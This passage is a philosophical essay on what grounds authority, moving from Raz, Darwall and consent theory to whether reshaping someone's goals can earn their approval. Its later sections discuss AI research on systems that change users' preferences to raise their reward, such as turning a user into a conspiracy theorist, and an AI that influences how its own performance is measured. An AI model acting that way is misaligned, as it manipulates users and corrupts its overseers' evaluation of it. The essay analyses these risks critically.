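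In *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right*, Himma (2026) also argues that authority requires more than power. The person giving orders must claim a right to give them, and those who receive them must treat that claim as plausible. The right comes from a system of rules that already governs the group, as a referee's right comes from the rules of the league. People need not believe in the system, as long as they go along with it, however reluctantly, and do not resist it openly and wholesale. Hostages usually obey their captors, but the captors have only what Himma calls bare power, because no such system gives them a right to give orders.

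He is writing about de facto authority, so his account is compatible with the view that moral authority needs a justification. He does hold that de facto authority requires threats. The sanctions can be mild, but they must be likely to deter enough people for the authority to achieve its aims at least minimally. A teacher who can give a failing grade meets this requirement.

Hart would have said that this turns authority into the gunman "writ large". Himma replies that he has often parked illegally in front of police officers, knowing he would get a ticket within moments, but that he would never defy a man with a gun. His example shows how different the two experiences are, but it less clearly supports his theory. If a parking ticket deters him so little, something other than the ticket may explain why most drivers accept that the police can issue one.

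Himma's two requirements explain why a new ruler so often looks for judges after a coup. Soldiers can give him the power to impose his will but not a plausible claim of right, which depends on a system of rules and on how other people respond to it. He can try to take over the old system, as Mirza did by keeping the courts open, or build a new one and wait for people to get used to it.

He might also try to change what people think. Himma notes that some hostages come to accept their captors as legitimate, but that we still hesitate to say the captors have authority over them, because captivity seems to have damaged the hostages' ability to consent. This exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of Himma's account, in which a claim of right is plausible if the people subject to it treat it as plausible. If a captor gains no authority by winning over his hostages, it is not obvious why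 a government should gain any by teaching its citizens for forty years to accept it.

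## Does knowing better give a right to command?

Neither force nor forty years of schooling seems to give a government a right to be obeyed. Knowledge looks like a better basis for that right, but Wolff thought that arguments from knowledge were bound to fail. Suppose a general who seizes power is also the best economist in the country, and tells people to obey him because his orders will make them better off. In Wolff's view, this argument fails even if the general is right about the economics.

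### The duty to judge for oneself

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolff held that every rational person has an inviolable duty to act on her own assessment of right and wrong whenever she acts. She violates that duty if she does something because she was told to, whatever she thinks of its merits. He concluded that no government can have legitimate authority, if such authority implies a duty to obey.

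Many anarchists make a milder argument, that hardly anybody has agreed to be governed. They accept that a person who did agree would have a duty to obey. Wolff disagrees, because he thinks she would be agreeing to neglect her duty to decide for herself.

But people who judge for themselves often judge badly. Suppose Mara finds an injured cyclist in the road. She thinks he would be more comfortable sitting up, but a paramedic tells her to keep him flat and hold his head still. If she acts on her own judgment, she may damage his spine. Raz thought it can be immoral to insist on acting autonomously when you would act better by following someone else.

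Someone could accept Wolff's duty and still agree with Raz, since Mara has judged for herself that the paramedic knows better. A bolder reply is that Wolff's duty does not exist. On this view, it matters only that Mara's act is reliably connected with the reasons for it, even if only the paramedic has thought of them.

### The service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is justified when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina.

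According to Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. For example, the members of a club want it to run well, so its board should make rules with that in mind. The board may also consider its own administrative needs, but these should not be its main concern.

The normal justification thesis is a test of whether the board has authority at all. It normally does if the members are likely to comply better with their own reasons by treating the board's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For Mara and her coach, the test is roughly:

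P(Mara does what she has most reason to do, given that she follows the coach) > P(Mara does what she has most reason to do, given that she decides for herself)

Suppose that on each of 100 mornings, either running or resting is the right choice for Mara. She would choose correctly on 70 of them on her own, while the coach's orders are correct on 85, so the coach passes the test.

These figures also show the point of the pre-emption thesis, that a directive replaces some of the subject's reasons rather than adding to them. If Mara obeyed only when she agreed with the coach, she would be following her own judgement every morning, and her score would fall back to 70. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the coach is right on 15 more of those mornings than Mara is. She does better by letting the order settle the matter even when she disagrees, although this means obeying 15 mistaken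 orders.

Raz added an independence condition, which requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. A yacht club member who has no interest in water toys loses nothing when the board makes decisions about them, but she might lose a good deal if it decided whom she could take sailing.

The test compares one person's judgement with one authority's, so the same authority can bind some people and not others. If Mara's teammate is a sports scientist who would choose correctly on 95 mornings, the coach has no authority over when that teammate should rest. Raz therefore doubted that any state has all the authority it claims, since states claim authority over everyone in their territory on almost any subject.

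Raz thought that a government's ability to coordinate people was a major source of its authority, and perhaps the main one. A legislature needs no special knowledge to tell people to drive on the left, but it does need them to listen. He held that a political authority can hardly be legitimate unless it also has de facto authority. On this view, a brilliant economist in exile whom nobody follows has no authority over anyone at home.

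### How would anyone know?

Raz also required that subjects be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Mara isn't bound by a coach whose record she can't find out about, however good it is. Placani thinks this requirement is much harder to satisfy than it looks, for three reasons.

People can accept something without believing it. A barrister, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis gives Mara a reason only to act as if the coach were a legitimate authority, which falls short of knowing that the coach is one.

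Placani next objects that Mara may have no way to compare the value of getting things right with the value of deciding for herself, in which case she can't tell whether the independence condition is met. Finally, what counts as getting things right is often vague. If Mara has fewer injuries under the coach but runs more slowly, it is unclear whether she has complied better with her reasons.

The objection about acceptance seems the weakest. For Raz, being bound by a duty is the same as having a reason that holds whatever you want and excludes competing reasons. If Mara has such a reason to follow the coach, there is no further fact about authority for her to be wrong about. The other two objections are more serious, though less so for small decisions, such as those about water toys, than for the large ones governments make.

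### The financial adviser

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks Raz's test gives authority to the wrong people. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) discusses his best-known example, in which Darwall imagines that he would provide better for his retirement if he followed a financial expert's directives. No one else depends on the money, and the value of making his own choices does not outweigh the benefit. The expert seems to pass Raz's test. Yet if Darwall ignores her and buys a boat, he has not wronged her, and she has no standing to demand that he sell it.

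Darwall's explanation is that authority over people always involves a standing to hold them to account. If a man is treading on Mara's foot, she can demand that he move, and he has to answer to her if he won't. Her standing to demand this doesn't depend on her knowing more than he does. Darwall argues that facts about who would benefit from obeying whom can never establish this standing. He says they are the wrong kind of reason, much as an offer of £1,000 is the wrong kind of reason to believe that it is sunny, because it is no evidence about the weather.

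Raz answered that he was explaining the power to impose duties, and that people can have a duty to do as an authority directs without owing that duty to the authority. He agreed that the financial expert has no practical authority, but he denied that she passes his test. She believes that Darwall should choose a particular pension fund if he is going to invest in one. Once she has told him so and he believes her, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do.

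This reply concedes that an expert's view about what is good to do is not enough for practical authority, because she can pass her conclusion on. She can't do the same with a decision that itself makes something the right thing to do. Raz's examples are coordination and making vague boundaries precise. Mara should turn up at six because the coach's announcement will bring everyone else at six, and she could not have worked that out beforehand, however much expertise she had.

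The reply also seems to leave out part of Raz's own test, which covers what people do as well as what they know. Someone may know that he should get up at seven but manage it only if he treats another person's order as final. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, imagine a man who hires a life coach to improve his self-discipline, and they think the coach's orders to get up are binding. They even suggest that an alarm clock with a recorded voice could have practical authority if following it reliably helped people act on their reasons, although Darwall had offered the alarm clock as an obvious example of something without authority.

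Star and Delmas do limit who has authority. Their example is a stranger who has secretly collected highly accurate information about you and arrives with a directive that could change your life. They think Raz can deny that the stranger has authority, because you have no well-grounded trust in him, whereas you would normally have checked the credentials of a coach you hired. This limit is sensible, but their basic idea still seems too broad. If anything that reliably gets people to do what they should has authority, it is hard to say how a coach differs from a good map.

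Viehoff's draft paper *Authority and Control* (2025) explains the adviser case more simply. Nobody is rationally required to get the highest return on her savings. An investor might prefer to avoid unethical companies, or to own a few shares in her favourite football club. The adviser therefore has authority, if she has any, only while her client chooses to let her directives settle what he buys. This explanation is better than Raz's because it does not depend on whether the adviser has already told her client the answer.

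### George's factory and Alf's friends

Thomas Christiano made the problem worse by adapting a story of Bernard Williams's. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he rightly believes that any other candidate would run it better. If he follows the Nazis' orders, and doesn't act on some of his reasons for and against doing what they direct, he will slow their production of weapons, which is what he has most reason to do. He seems to comply better with his reasons by following the orders, so Raz's test implies that the Nazis have authority over him.

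The dependence thesis does not obviously help. The Nazis don't base their orders on George's reasons, but the thesis concerns how authorities should behave, not who counts as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Raz could answer that the Nazis have only a power to change George's duties, not a right to rule him. But it sounds perverse to grant them even that power. One could instead require a relation of authority to belong to a minimally just system. The Nazi state might then have had some authority over traffic, but its orders to George would be thuggery that he had good reason to go along with.

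The encyclopedia also gives a gentler example, in which government psychologists could issue directives that would lead a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose for himself. Raz answers with the independence condition. It is better for Alf to choose his friends on his own imperfect understanding than to have excellent friends on government orders. Most people would agree about friends, but the condition provides no method for deciding which other choices people should make for themselves. Alf's diet, career and savings all seem to fall somewhere between his friendships and how fast he drives past a school.

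Two philosophers have suggested changes that might deal with George's case. Nathan Adams argues that an authority also needs standing to issue commands. It must be trustworthy enough and recognise the responsibility that comes with being able to change other people's duties. The Nazis meet neither condition. Andrei Marmor separates justified authority, which is having the power to impose duties, from legitimate authority. Someone could have this power despite compelling moral reasons against her having it. The Nazis' authority over George might then be justified but not legitimate.

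Both proposals still allow that the Nazis exercise a normative power over George, but Raz's definition of normative powers gives a reason to deny this. On that definition, people have such a power only if it is valuable for them to have it. It is good that George carries out the Nazis' orders badly, but there is nothing good about their being able to impose duties on him. They have only changed his circumstances, as a pedestrian changes a driver's when she steps in front of the car. Raz never explained how this definition fits with the normal justification thesis.

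### Giving orders to people who know more

Viehoff doubts that good judgement is at the centre of authority at all. He thinks authority is a tool for controlling what other people do merely by telling them, without having to watch, threaten or pay them. He calls authority that binds "de jure" and keeps the word "legitimate" for authority that is also morally unobjectionable. Someone normally has de jure authority over another person on three conditions:

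1. It is valuable for her to be able to control the other person's actions by her say-so.
2. The other person has reason to help bring about that value by letting her directives control what he does.
3. Nothing defeats that reason.

In one of Viehoff's examples, a head chef tells her sous-chef to poach the fish instead of frying it because she has changed the rest of the menu. The sous-chef may know far more about fish than she does. Her control is valuable because somebody has to fit the dishes together, and neither of them wants to spend the evening watching what everyone else is cooking. Viehoff also imagines a woman with severe motor neurone disease who can't move her body. Her interest in controlling her surroundings might be important enough to give her authority over a helper, even though she doesn't claim to be wiser than he is.

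This account helps answer an objection about mistaken orders. Critics of Raz say that even if Mara has good reason to adopt a habit of following the coach, she has no reason to follow the particular orders that are mistaken. Viehoff replies that on every occasion she has a reason to let the coach's directives control what she does. If the sous-chef carried out only the orders he agreed with, the head chef could no longer plan a meal around him.

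Viehoff accepts that the dictator's petulant child has de jure authority over the minister, though he thinks this authority is morally objectionable. It is hard to believe that the child has such authority, for the same reason as in the case of George and the Nazis. But the chef example does seem to show that people can have authority without superior expertise.

### Rival grounds for a right to rule

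Other philosophers give competence a smaller part, or none. They differ over what a would-be authority needs:

| Account | What a would-be authority needs | What superior competence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The voluntary agreement of each person it governs | A good reason to agree |
| Functionalist | To be necessary for something that people are morally required to bring about, such as basic security | Much of the case, but only for that purpose |
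| Reasonable consensus | Basic principles that all reasonable members of society can accept | Nothing, unless those principles give it a role |
| Democratic | A procedure that gives every citizen an equal say | A better chance of persuading the others |

Locke argued that adults are equally free by nature, so nobody is born under another person's command. A. John Simmons concludes that only consent can waive someone's right not to have others impose duties on her. Locke put limits even on consent, which could not entitle a ruler to enslave his subjects. He also thought that people consent tacitly by living in a country. Hume compared them to a man whom others have carried aboard a ship, and who can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. The man's staying on board hardly shows that he accepts the captain's authority. (Whether consent counts when somebody has manipulated a person into giving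 it is a further difficulty.)

On this view, an expert everyone ought to follow has no authority over the one person who refuses, even if he refuses out of spite. Functionalists think this gives far too much weight to bad reasons. They hold that some ends are so urgent that a state may rule to achieve them whether or not people agree.

Simmons answers with a story in which one state annexes part of another against the inhabitants' will, then gives them security and justice. If providing these were enough for legitimacy, the new rulers would be legitimate, which seems wrong. A functionalist can reply that real annexations nearly always bring injustice and violence, and that our reaction to the story reflects this. Anna Stilz thinks the story also shows that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities. Someone who lives under institutions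 that don't may find it hard to see herself as directing her own life.

Simmons also points out that Amnesty International can't charge dues to people who never joined, even if they have excellent reasons to support it. Functionalists have to explain why a state is different. Their best answer is that, besides promoting justice, a state settles who owns what and which contracts count, and until some body has done that, people can't know how to treat each other justly. This answer supports the state's authority only where people need a single body to coordinate them. It would not support the authority of a government department that was merely very good at choosing people's careers.

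Democratic theorists such as Christiano start from the fact that people who share laws, schools and taxes disagree about how to arrange them, and nobody can get her way without someone else losing out. A fair vote treats everyone as an equal, so the best economist in the country gets only one vote on the tax rate. A citizen who ignores the result because she knows better is claiming a right to settle the matter for everyone else. She therefore has a duty to accept the majority's decision even when she is right, unless that decision undermines the basic equality that made the vote binding.

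*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* and Rondel's *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) both conclude that Raz's account can't explain this kind of authority. Rondel argues that a democratic decision can give people moral reasons to comply that do not depend entirely on how sound the decision is. A follower of Raz could answer that people already have reason to treat others as equals, and that they do so better by obeying the law. This is true, but it makes the quality of the legislature's judgement much less important than the coach's was in Mara's case, where the coach's authority depended entirely on being right more often than she was.

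David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge automatically confers authority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the idea to *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the program at sentencing if they were warned about its limitations, but did not let it determine the sentence. Later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Rost argues that even predicting better than any judge would not in itself give a program the right to decide how long somebody spends in prison.

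Raz never thought that expertise was enough to give someone a right to command, so Estlund's warning doesn't refute him. It does count against using the normal justification thesis without the other conditions.

### When the subject cannot check

The coach was right on 85 mornings and Mara on 70, but someone had to judge whether they were right each morning. Rost asks what would happen if only the ruler could judge this. He imagines an artificial system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited field, such as verifying that countries comply with treaties. People can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

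Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of rulers and ruled. A diligent reader can follow even a 200-page judicial opinion. But if an AI system's reasoning goes beyond what any human mind can follow, citizens can't assess whether its decisions rest on principles they could reasonably accept. Better tools for looking inside the system would help only if its reasoning were hidden, rather than too hard for people to follow.

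The service conception looks more promising to Rost, because people need only assess the system's record, as legislators already do when they compare a central bank's performance with an inflation target. But such a system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict how people would measure its performance, and influence the measurements. People would then need to judge whether they were measuring the right things, and perhaps only the system could tell.

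This is a serious problem for Raz's requirement that subjects be able to know an authority is reliable. But it doesn't follow that a great difference in ability always rules out authority. A club chess player can't follow the reasoning of a modern chess program, but she can see that it wins. The problem arises when only the superior party can recognise a good result.

Small children can't check their parents' record either, yet almost everyone thinks parents have authority over them. One explanation is that other adults can check it for them and step in if things go badly. Authority may therefore depend less on whether subjects are comparable to their ruler than on whether somebody independent is. Rost's imagined system would have no such independent checker unless people could trust another system to do the checking.

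Dahl also opposed rule by those who know best, because he thought no group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue it would require. A sufficiently capable AI system might have the knowledge, so anyone who still opposed its rule would need another objection. Consent and democratic theorists already have one. Their objections to the general don't depend on his being bad at economics, and would apply equally to a ruler who never made a mistake.

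Even on the accounts that tie authority to competence, the general would have less authority than he hoped for, and no right to choose Alf's friends. On Raz's account, the general's forecasts may give people reason to believe him, but he gains a right to be obeyed only where his decisions add something his advice could not, such as a single date for changing the currency. People would also have to be following him already and be able to find out how well he had done. A functionalist could accept that he had authority to prevent a famine if nobody else could, but not to reorganise the universities. Viehoff would ask whether it was valuable for the general to control what people do, and whether they had an undefeated reason to let him.

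## Can changing someone's goals win valid approval?

If the general's policies don't suit what people want, he could try to change what they want. The people whose goals he changed would sincerely approve of him, and their new goals might even justify that approval. This is the self-validation problem. If A reshapes B's goals and B then endorses A's direction, it is unclear whether B's endorsement gives A any right to direct B.

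Suppose Mara's app now offers her a daily plan that sets out when to run, eat, sleep and practise, and invites her to treat it as binding. In spring, she wanted above all to play the violin well. After months of running videos, she wants above all to run a marathon. The scores show how well each way of living serves her goals:

| | Following the app | Choosing for herself |
|---|---|---|
| By her old goals | 3 | 8 |
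| By her new goals | 9 | 5 |

Mara would have lost 5 points by following the app in spring, but by autumn she gains 4. The plan is the same and the app has no more information about running than it did before, so the difference comes entirely from how the app changed Mara.

On Raz's service conception, following an authority has to help people do what they already have reason to do. The app fails this test in spring and seems to pass it in autumn. Raz did guard against the simplest kind of self-justification. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains that the test counts only reasons that apply to someone regardless of the authority's command. Otherwise anyone could pass by issuing orders, since each order would create a reason that people would best act on by obeying. But the videos were not orders, and Mara would want to run a marathon whatever the plan told her, so nothing in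 Raz's wording plainly excludes that goal.

Raz could reply that wanting something gives nobody a reason to do it, because he thought reasons come from what is valuable. This reply works against an app that makes people want to count blades of grass. It works less well here, because running a marathon is worth doing, and because Raz also thought that people partly define what is valuable for them by taking up projects and commitments. Mara has taken up running, so she now has reasons to train that she lacked in spring. Raz also regarded manipulation as an invasion of autonomy, and his independence condition protects decisions that people should make for themselves. But that condition concerns whether Mara should decide about her own training, not who gave her the goals that guide her decision.

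Amending the test to leave out every reason that the would-be authority has created would go too far. Mara's first violin teacher gave her a love of music, and most of Mara's reasons for doing what the teacher said about bowing depended on that love. The amended test would leave out those reasons, so the teacher would lose authority over Mara by inspiring her.

Consent theory has a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, which include that everyone must understand the act as consent and that the consequences of refusing must not be too bad. Mara could go further and consent expressly, by pressing a button marked "I agree to follow the plan", which she is free to ignore. Simmons's conditions cover her situation when she decides, but not how she came to want to press the button. According to Kirby, Raz thought consent could at most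 make up the difference for an authority that narrowly failed his other conditions.

### Is it enough that she approves now?

Perhaps Mara's present approval is all that matters. She is an adult who knows what she wants, and it would be insulting to tell her that her goals are not really hers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a similar view, that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it, however she came to have it.

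John Stuart Mill offers some support. He argued that people are generally the best judges of their own interests, but he allowed exceptions, some of which Gerald Dworkin quotes in *Paternalism*. Mill trusted people's judgement most when it rested on "present, personal experience", and less when they tried to settle their distant future in advance. He also wrote that the "uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". In spring, Mara had never run further than the bus stop, but by autumn she knows what running is like, so her old score of 3 may have partly reflected ignorance.

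This is a good reason not to treat old goals as sacred. But an experience can also make someone a worse judge of whether she should have had it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) adapts a case from Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but a child conceived three months later would face no such risk. If she goes ahead now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, even though she should have waited.

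Pettigrew discusses nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice looks without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given ideal conditions for reflection. Pettigrew imagines someone who mildly prefers a childless life, rating it at 12 and parenthood at 8. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will come to rate parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 4, so the nudge passes this test easily. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no unique answer about life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with either choice.

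Requiring people's approval both before and after the change would rule out the app, since Mara's old goals favour choosing for herself. But approval at both times isn't enough either. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a man rates parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. Once he is a parent, he will rate them at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, yet he would be giving up a life worth 120 to him now for one that will be worth 12 to him then.

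Pettigrew's solution is to average the scores that a person gives at different times, using weights that she can choose within limits. If Mara in spring gives her present self three times the weight of her future self, following the app scores:

(3/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 9) = 4.5

If she keeps choosing for herself, her goals don't change and the average is 8. The app therefore fails, and would pass only if she gave her future self more than five-sixths of the weight.

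A more powerful app could pass with the same weights if it made Mara so keen on running that she rated the plan above 23, because the average would then rise above 8. Pettigrew accepts a similar result for the reluctant parent, whose averages favour adopting by 38 to 12. He had earlier said that this nudge did not seem legitimate, and he was probably right the first time. Under averaging, the more enthusiasm an influence produces, the more easily it passes. Averaging also assumes that a 9 from the new Mara means as much as a 9 from the old one.

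### Approval that power has produced

Another response is to disregard Mara's approval because of where it came from. Bernard Williams (2005) argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that a state has to offer each of its subjects a justification of its power. Otherwise, its rule is no different from one group of people terrorising another. Because coercive power can drill people into accepting a justification, Williams adopted what he called the critical theory principle, under which their acceptance does not count if it was "produced by" the same coercive power being justified.

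Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains that such a justification is circular, because the ruler relies on her power to justify that same power. Unlike Beetham's criteria, the principle can handle the case of the government that spent forty years teaching its citizens to approve of it. Their approval doesn't count in its favor, so the government has to justify itself in some other way. It may be able to, so the failure of this one argument does not show that the government is illegitimate.

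Mara's app did not coerce her, so the principle as Williams worded it doesn't apply. Aytac notes that Williams had given it a much broader scope in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), where any power that justifies itself might count. If we extend the principle to every kind of influence, Mara's autumn scores no longer count, and the app loses 3 to 8.

Williams admitted that it is hard to say what "produced by" means. Suppose a state makes children go to school, where they learn to read, and some of them later read the constitution and approve of it. Compulsory schooling helped produce their approval, but it would be absurd to ignore their approval for that reason. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes a counterfactual version of Williams's test, which is whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. A similar test works for Mara,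 who would not have accepted the plan without the videos. It works less well for the readers of the constitution, who might have had no opinion about constitutions without school. A usable version of the principle probably has to depend on whether the power helped people assess it or made them less able to.

Aytac thinks the principle also excludes too much. Some people accept a state's justification because its power over others is part of their social identity. The state's power has produced their acceptance, but the state is not dominating them. Aytac concludes that the principle does not fit a theory like Williams's, which defines legitimacy by contrast with domination. This may be right about the theory, but the approval of people who enjoy seeing the state control others is poor evidence that its power is justified, especially to those others.

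### Sour grapes and the history of a desire

People's goals can also change because they have lost the chance to achieve them. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he meant only a non-conscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable, and that people adapt in other ways too. Elster was concerned with theories on which justice means satisfying people's wants. On such a theory, keeping the fox away from the grapes does not make the fox worse off.

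The app did not take away Mara's violin, so her love of running is not sour grapes. But her score for choosing for herself also fell, from 8 to 5. Suppose running has left her too tired to practise, she has lost her solos, and she now says she never cared about them. The fall in her score would then look like the fox's change of mind. Even if we restore the 8, though, the app still scores higher, by 9 to 8, so Elster's idea explains part of what happened to Mara but not the most important part.

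Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics do. A Stoic and the fox might be equally content without grapes, but they got there differently. Historical accounts of autonomy extend this idea to all desires. In John Christman's version, a desire is autonomous, roughly, if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it, and nothing was distorting her reflection. In April, Mara would probably have deleted the app if she had seen a chart of what it was doing to her. Her wish to run a marathon would then fail Christman's test, though Frankfurt would count it as hers.

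An account like this would have helped Mill. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Hart complained that Mill thought of the average person as a middle-aged man whose desires were fairly fixed and not easily stimulated by outsiders.

The historical view explains better than the others why the app's success seems hollow. However, it's unclear whether to ask Mara as she is now or as she was in April. If she sees the chart today, she may shrug and say she is grateful. In April she would have objected, but she might also have objected to things that did her good. If an influence she never examined can undermine a desire, it can presumably also undermine the standards she uses to reflect on that desire, and most people got their standards in childhood from adults they did not choose.

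### Parents and teachers

Mara's father started her on the violin when she was five. She hated it, but he made her practise for half an hour a day. By the time she was ten, she loved it. He changed her more deeply than the app did, and with more force, but few people would say he wronged her.

Most people would also say that Mara's father had a right to make her practise. But he did not gain this right by shaping her goals, because he already had it when she was five, before the shaping had worked. An aunt whose records did even more to make Mara love music never had any authority over her. Her father lost his authority when she grew up, although she still loved the violin. If producing someone's goals were enough for authority, Mara would still have to practise at thirty whenever he told her to. Locke's claim that people are naturally free from command applied only to adults, and Mill limited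 his defence of liberty to people "of ripe years".

Her father presumably had authority because a small child needs someone to make decisions for her and he was responsible for her. He would have had it even if she had grown up to resent the violin. A father who trained his daughter to be servile could not defend himself by saying she was content. A grown child's approval is some evidence that her upbringing went well, but it is not what gave her parents the right to bring her up.

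Shaping a child's goals is also easier to justify because nobody can leave them alone. Mara at five had no settled ambitions for her father to override, and if he hadn't influenced her, television and other children would have. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that many traditions treat this kind of shaping as a responsibility. Aristotle thought moral education should form people's desires through habit, and some democratic theorists think institutions should develop tolerance and fairness.

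Adults sometimes ask for their goals to be changed. At nineteen, Mara went to a conservatoire partly to improve her taste in music, and agreed to do what her teacher told her. By the end, she thought some of her old favourites were rubbish, and she approved of the teacher. But the teacher didn't need that approval, because Mara had given permission before the teacher had any influence over her. Such permission has limits, and asking for better taste in music would not have entitled the teacher to change Mara's politics. The app had no permission at all. Its maker could have asked Mara in spring whether she wanted help to become a runner. If she had agreed, whether she approved in autumn would matter much less.

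### Optimising for goals that can change

Developers often train software to maximise a score based on how people react to it, whereas parents need not be trying to win their children's approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the software can also change those people. At the time, most methods for making AI systems act on human preferences used a single fixed reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number.

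In this model, an action can change both the world and a person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. The designer has to choose which θ to use when evaluating an action.

Mara's scores depend heavily on this choice. Suppose she follows the plan for seven months and her goals change after the first month. Without the app's influence, she would have kept her old goals.

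| Whose scores count | Following the app | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward: the goals she started with | 7 × 3 = 21 | 7 × 8 = 56 |
| Real-time reward: the goals she has each month | 3 + (6 × 9) = 57 | 7 × 8 = 56 |
| Final reward: the goals she ends up with | 7 × 9 = 63 | 7 × 8 = 56 |

A system that maximised initial reward would leave Mara alone, but the other two rules favour changing her. With real-time reward, the choice depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over six months, changing her and leaving her alone would tie at 48.

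Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one scores −100 and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and showing him each later one scores +100. By the third, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises real-time reward will convert him. Final reward gives an even stronger incentive to change people, because it ignores their earlier objections. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles maximising final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it.

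Initial reward can lock people into the goals they start with, even though it looks like the safest option. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one, and would have pulled him back if he had drifted away. Initial reward can also lead to a change in goals. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition turns him into one, and he then hates being one.

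Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious. Under their most careful rule, a system may act only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule would block the plan because Mara, judging by her old goals, would rate it worse than doing nothing. It would also have blocked her violin lessons, because she would have objected to them at age five.

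We can't determine from the mathematics alone which vetoes to respect. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If the −100 came from a child's first music lesson and each +100 from a later one, most people would want the lessons to go ahead.

### Choosing a baseline

Any measure of the app's influence needs a baseline, meaning the path that Mara's goals would otherwise have taken. Carroll and colleagues use what would happen if the system did nothing. On their definition, the app influences Mara's goals if:

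P(her goals over time, given what the app does) ≠ P(her goals over time, given that it does nothing)

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences, and propose using a comparison of this kind to limit how much. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences we would expect Mara to have with the app and those we would expect her to have under a baseline policy. The app would have to keep every Δ(t) below a cap and their sum within an influence budget.

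Suppose Mara's desire to run would have stayed at 2 without the app, but rises to 3, 4, 5 and 6 over four months with it. The distances from 2 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. If the cap on each distance is 3 and the budget for their total is 8, the app breaks both limits in the fourth month.

Kanwal and Tran's cap has two faults, both of which look fixable. First, they describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits distance from the baseline. An app that took Mara from 2 to 5 in a month would stay within the cap, while one that moved her by a point a month would eventually exceed it. Second, the formula compares average expectations, so an app that was equally likely to make her love running or hate it might seem to have no influence. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, that app would count as influencing her, because the definition compares probabilities.

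It will be harder to make the limit distinguish good changes from bad ones. Mara's violin lessons would have exceeded almost any budget, while a small push towards an eating disorder might not. Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, including that a system must not make people's factual errors worse and that people must endorse how things turned out. But they judge endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end, which the system may have shaped, so the cap and the budget have to prevent the system from manufacturing the endorsement it needs.

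Whether they can do this depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings, but say that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. If a human coach would also have taken Mara from 3 to 6 in four months, the app's influence is 10 by the first baseline and zero by the second. The first baseline assumes that the path Mara was already on deserves protection, while the second assumes that a coach could acceptably have changed her that much. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. By that baseline, an app that helped a gambler lose the urge to gamble would be using up its budget.

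"Doing nothing" may not even have a clear meaning, since without this app Mara might well have used another. A maker that chose its most aggressive competitor as the baseline could report that it had hardly influenced anyone. Letting users choose the baseline would be fairer, but if they chose after years of using the app, the app might have given them their idea of a normal amount of influence.

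## What does an AI system gain by changing people's goals?

Experimenters can choose a fairer baseline than an app's maker might. They have some people talk to a persuasive chatbot and others talk to a chatbot about something harmless, then compare the two groups. Researchers ran several large trials like this in 2025 and 2026. Most measured what people believed or chose right after a conversation, and only a few measured what they wanted weeks later.

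### Changed beliefs

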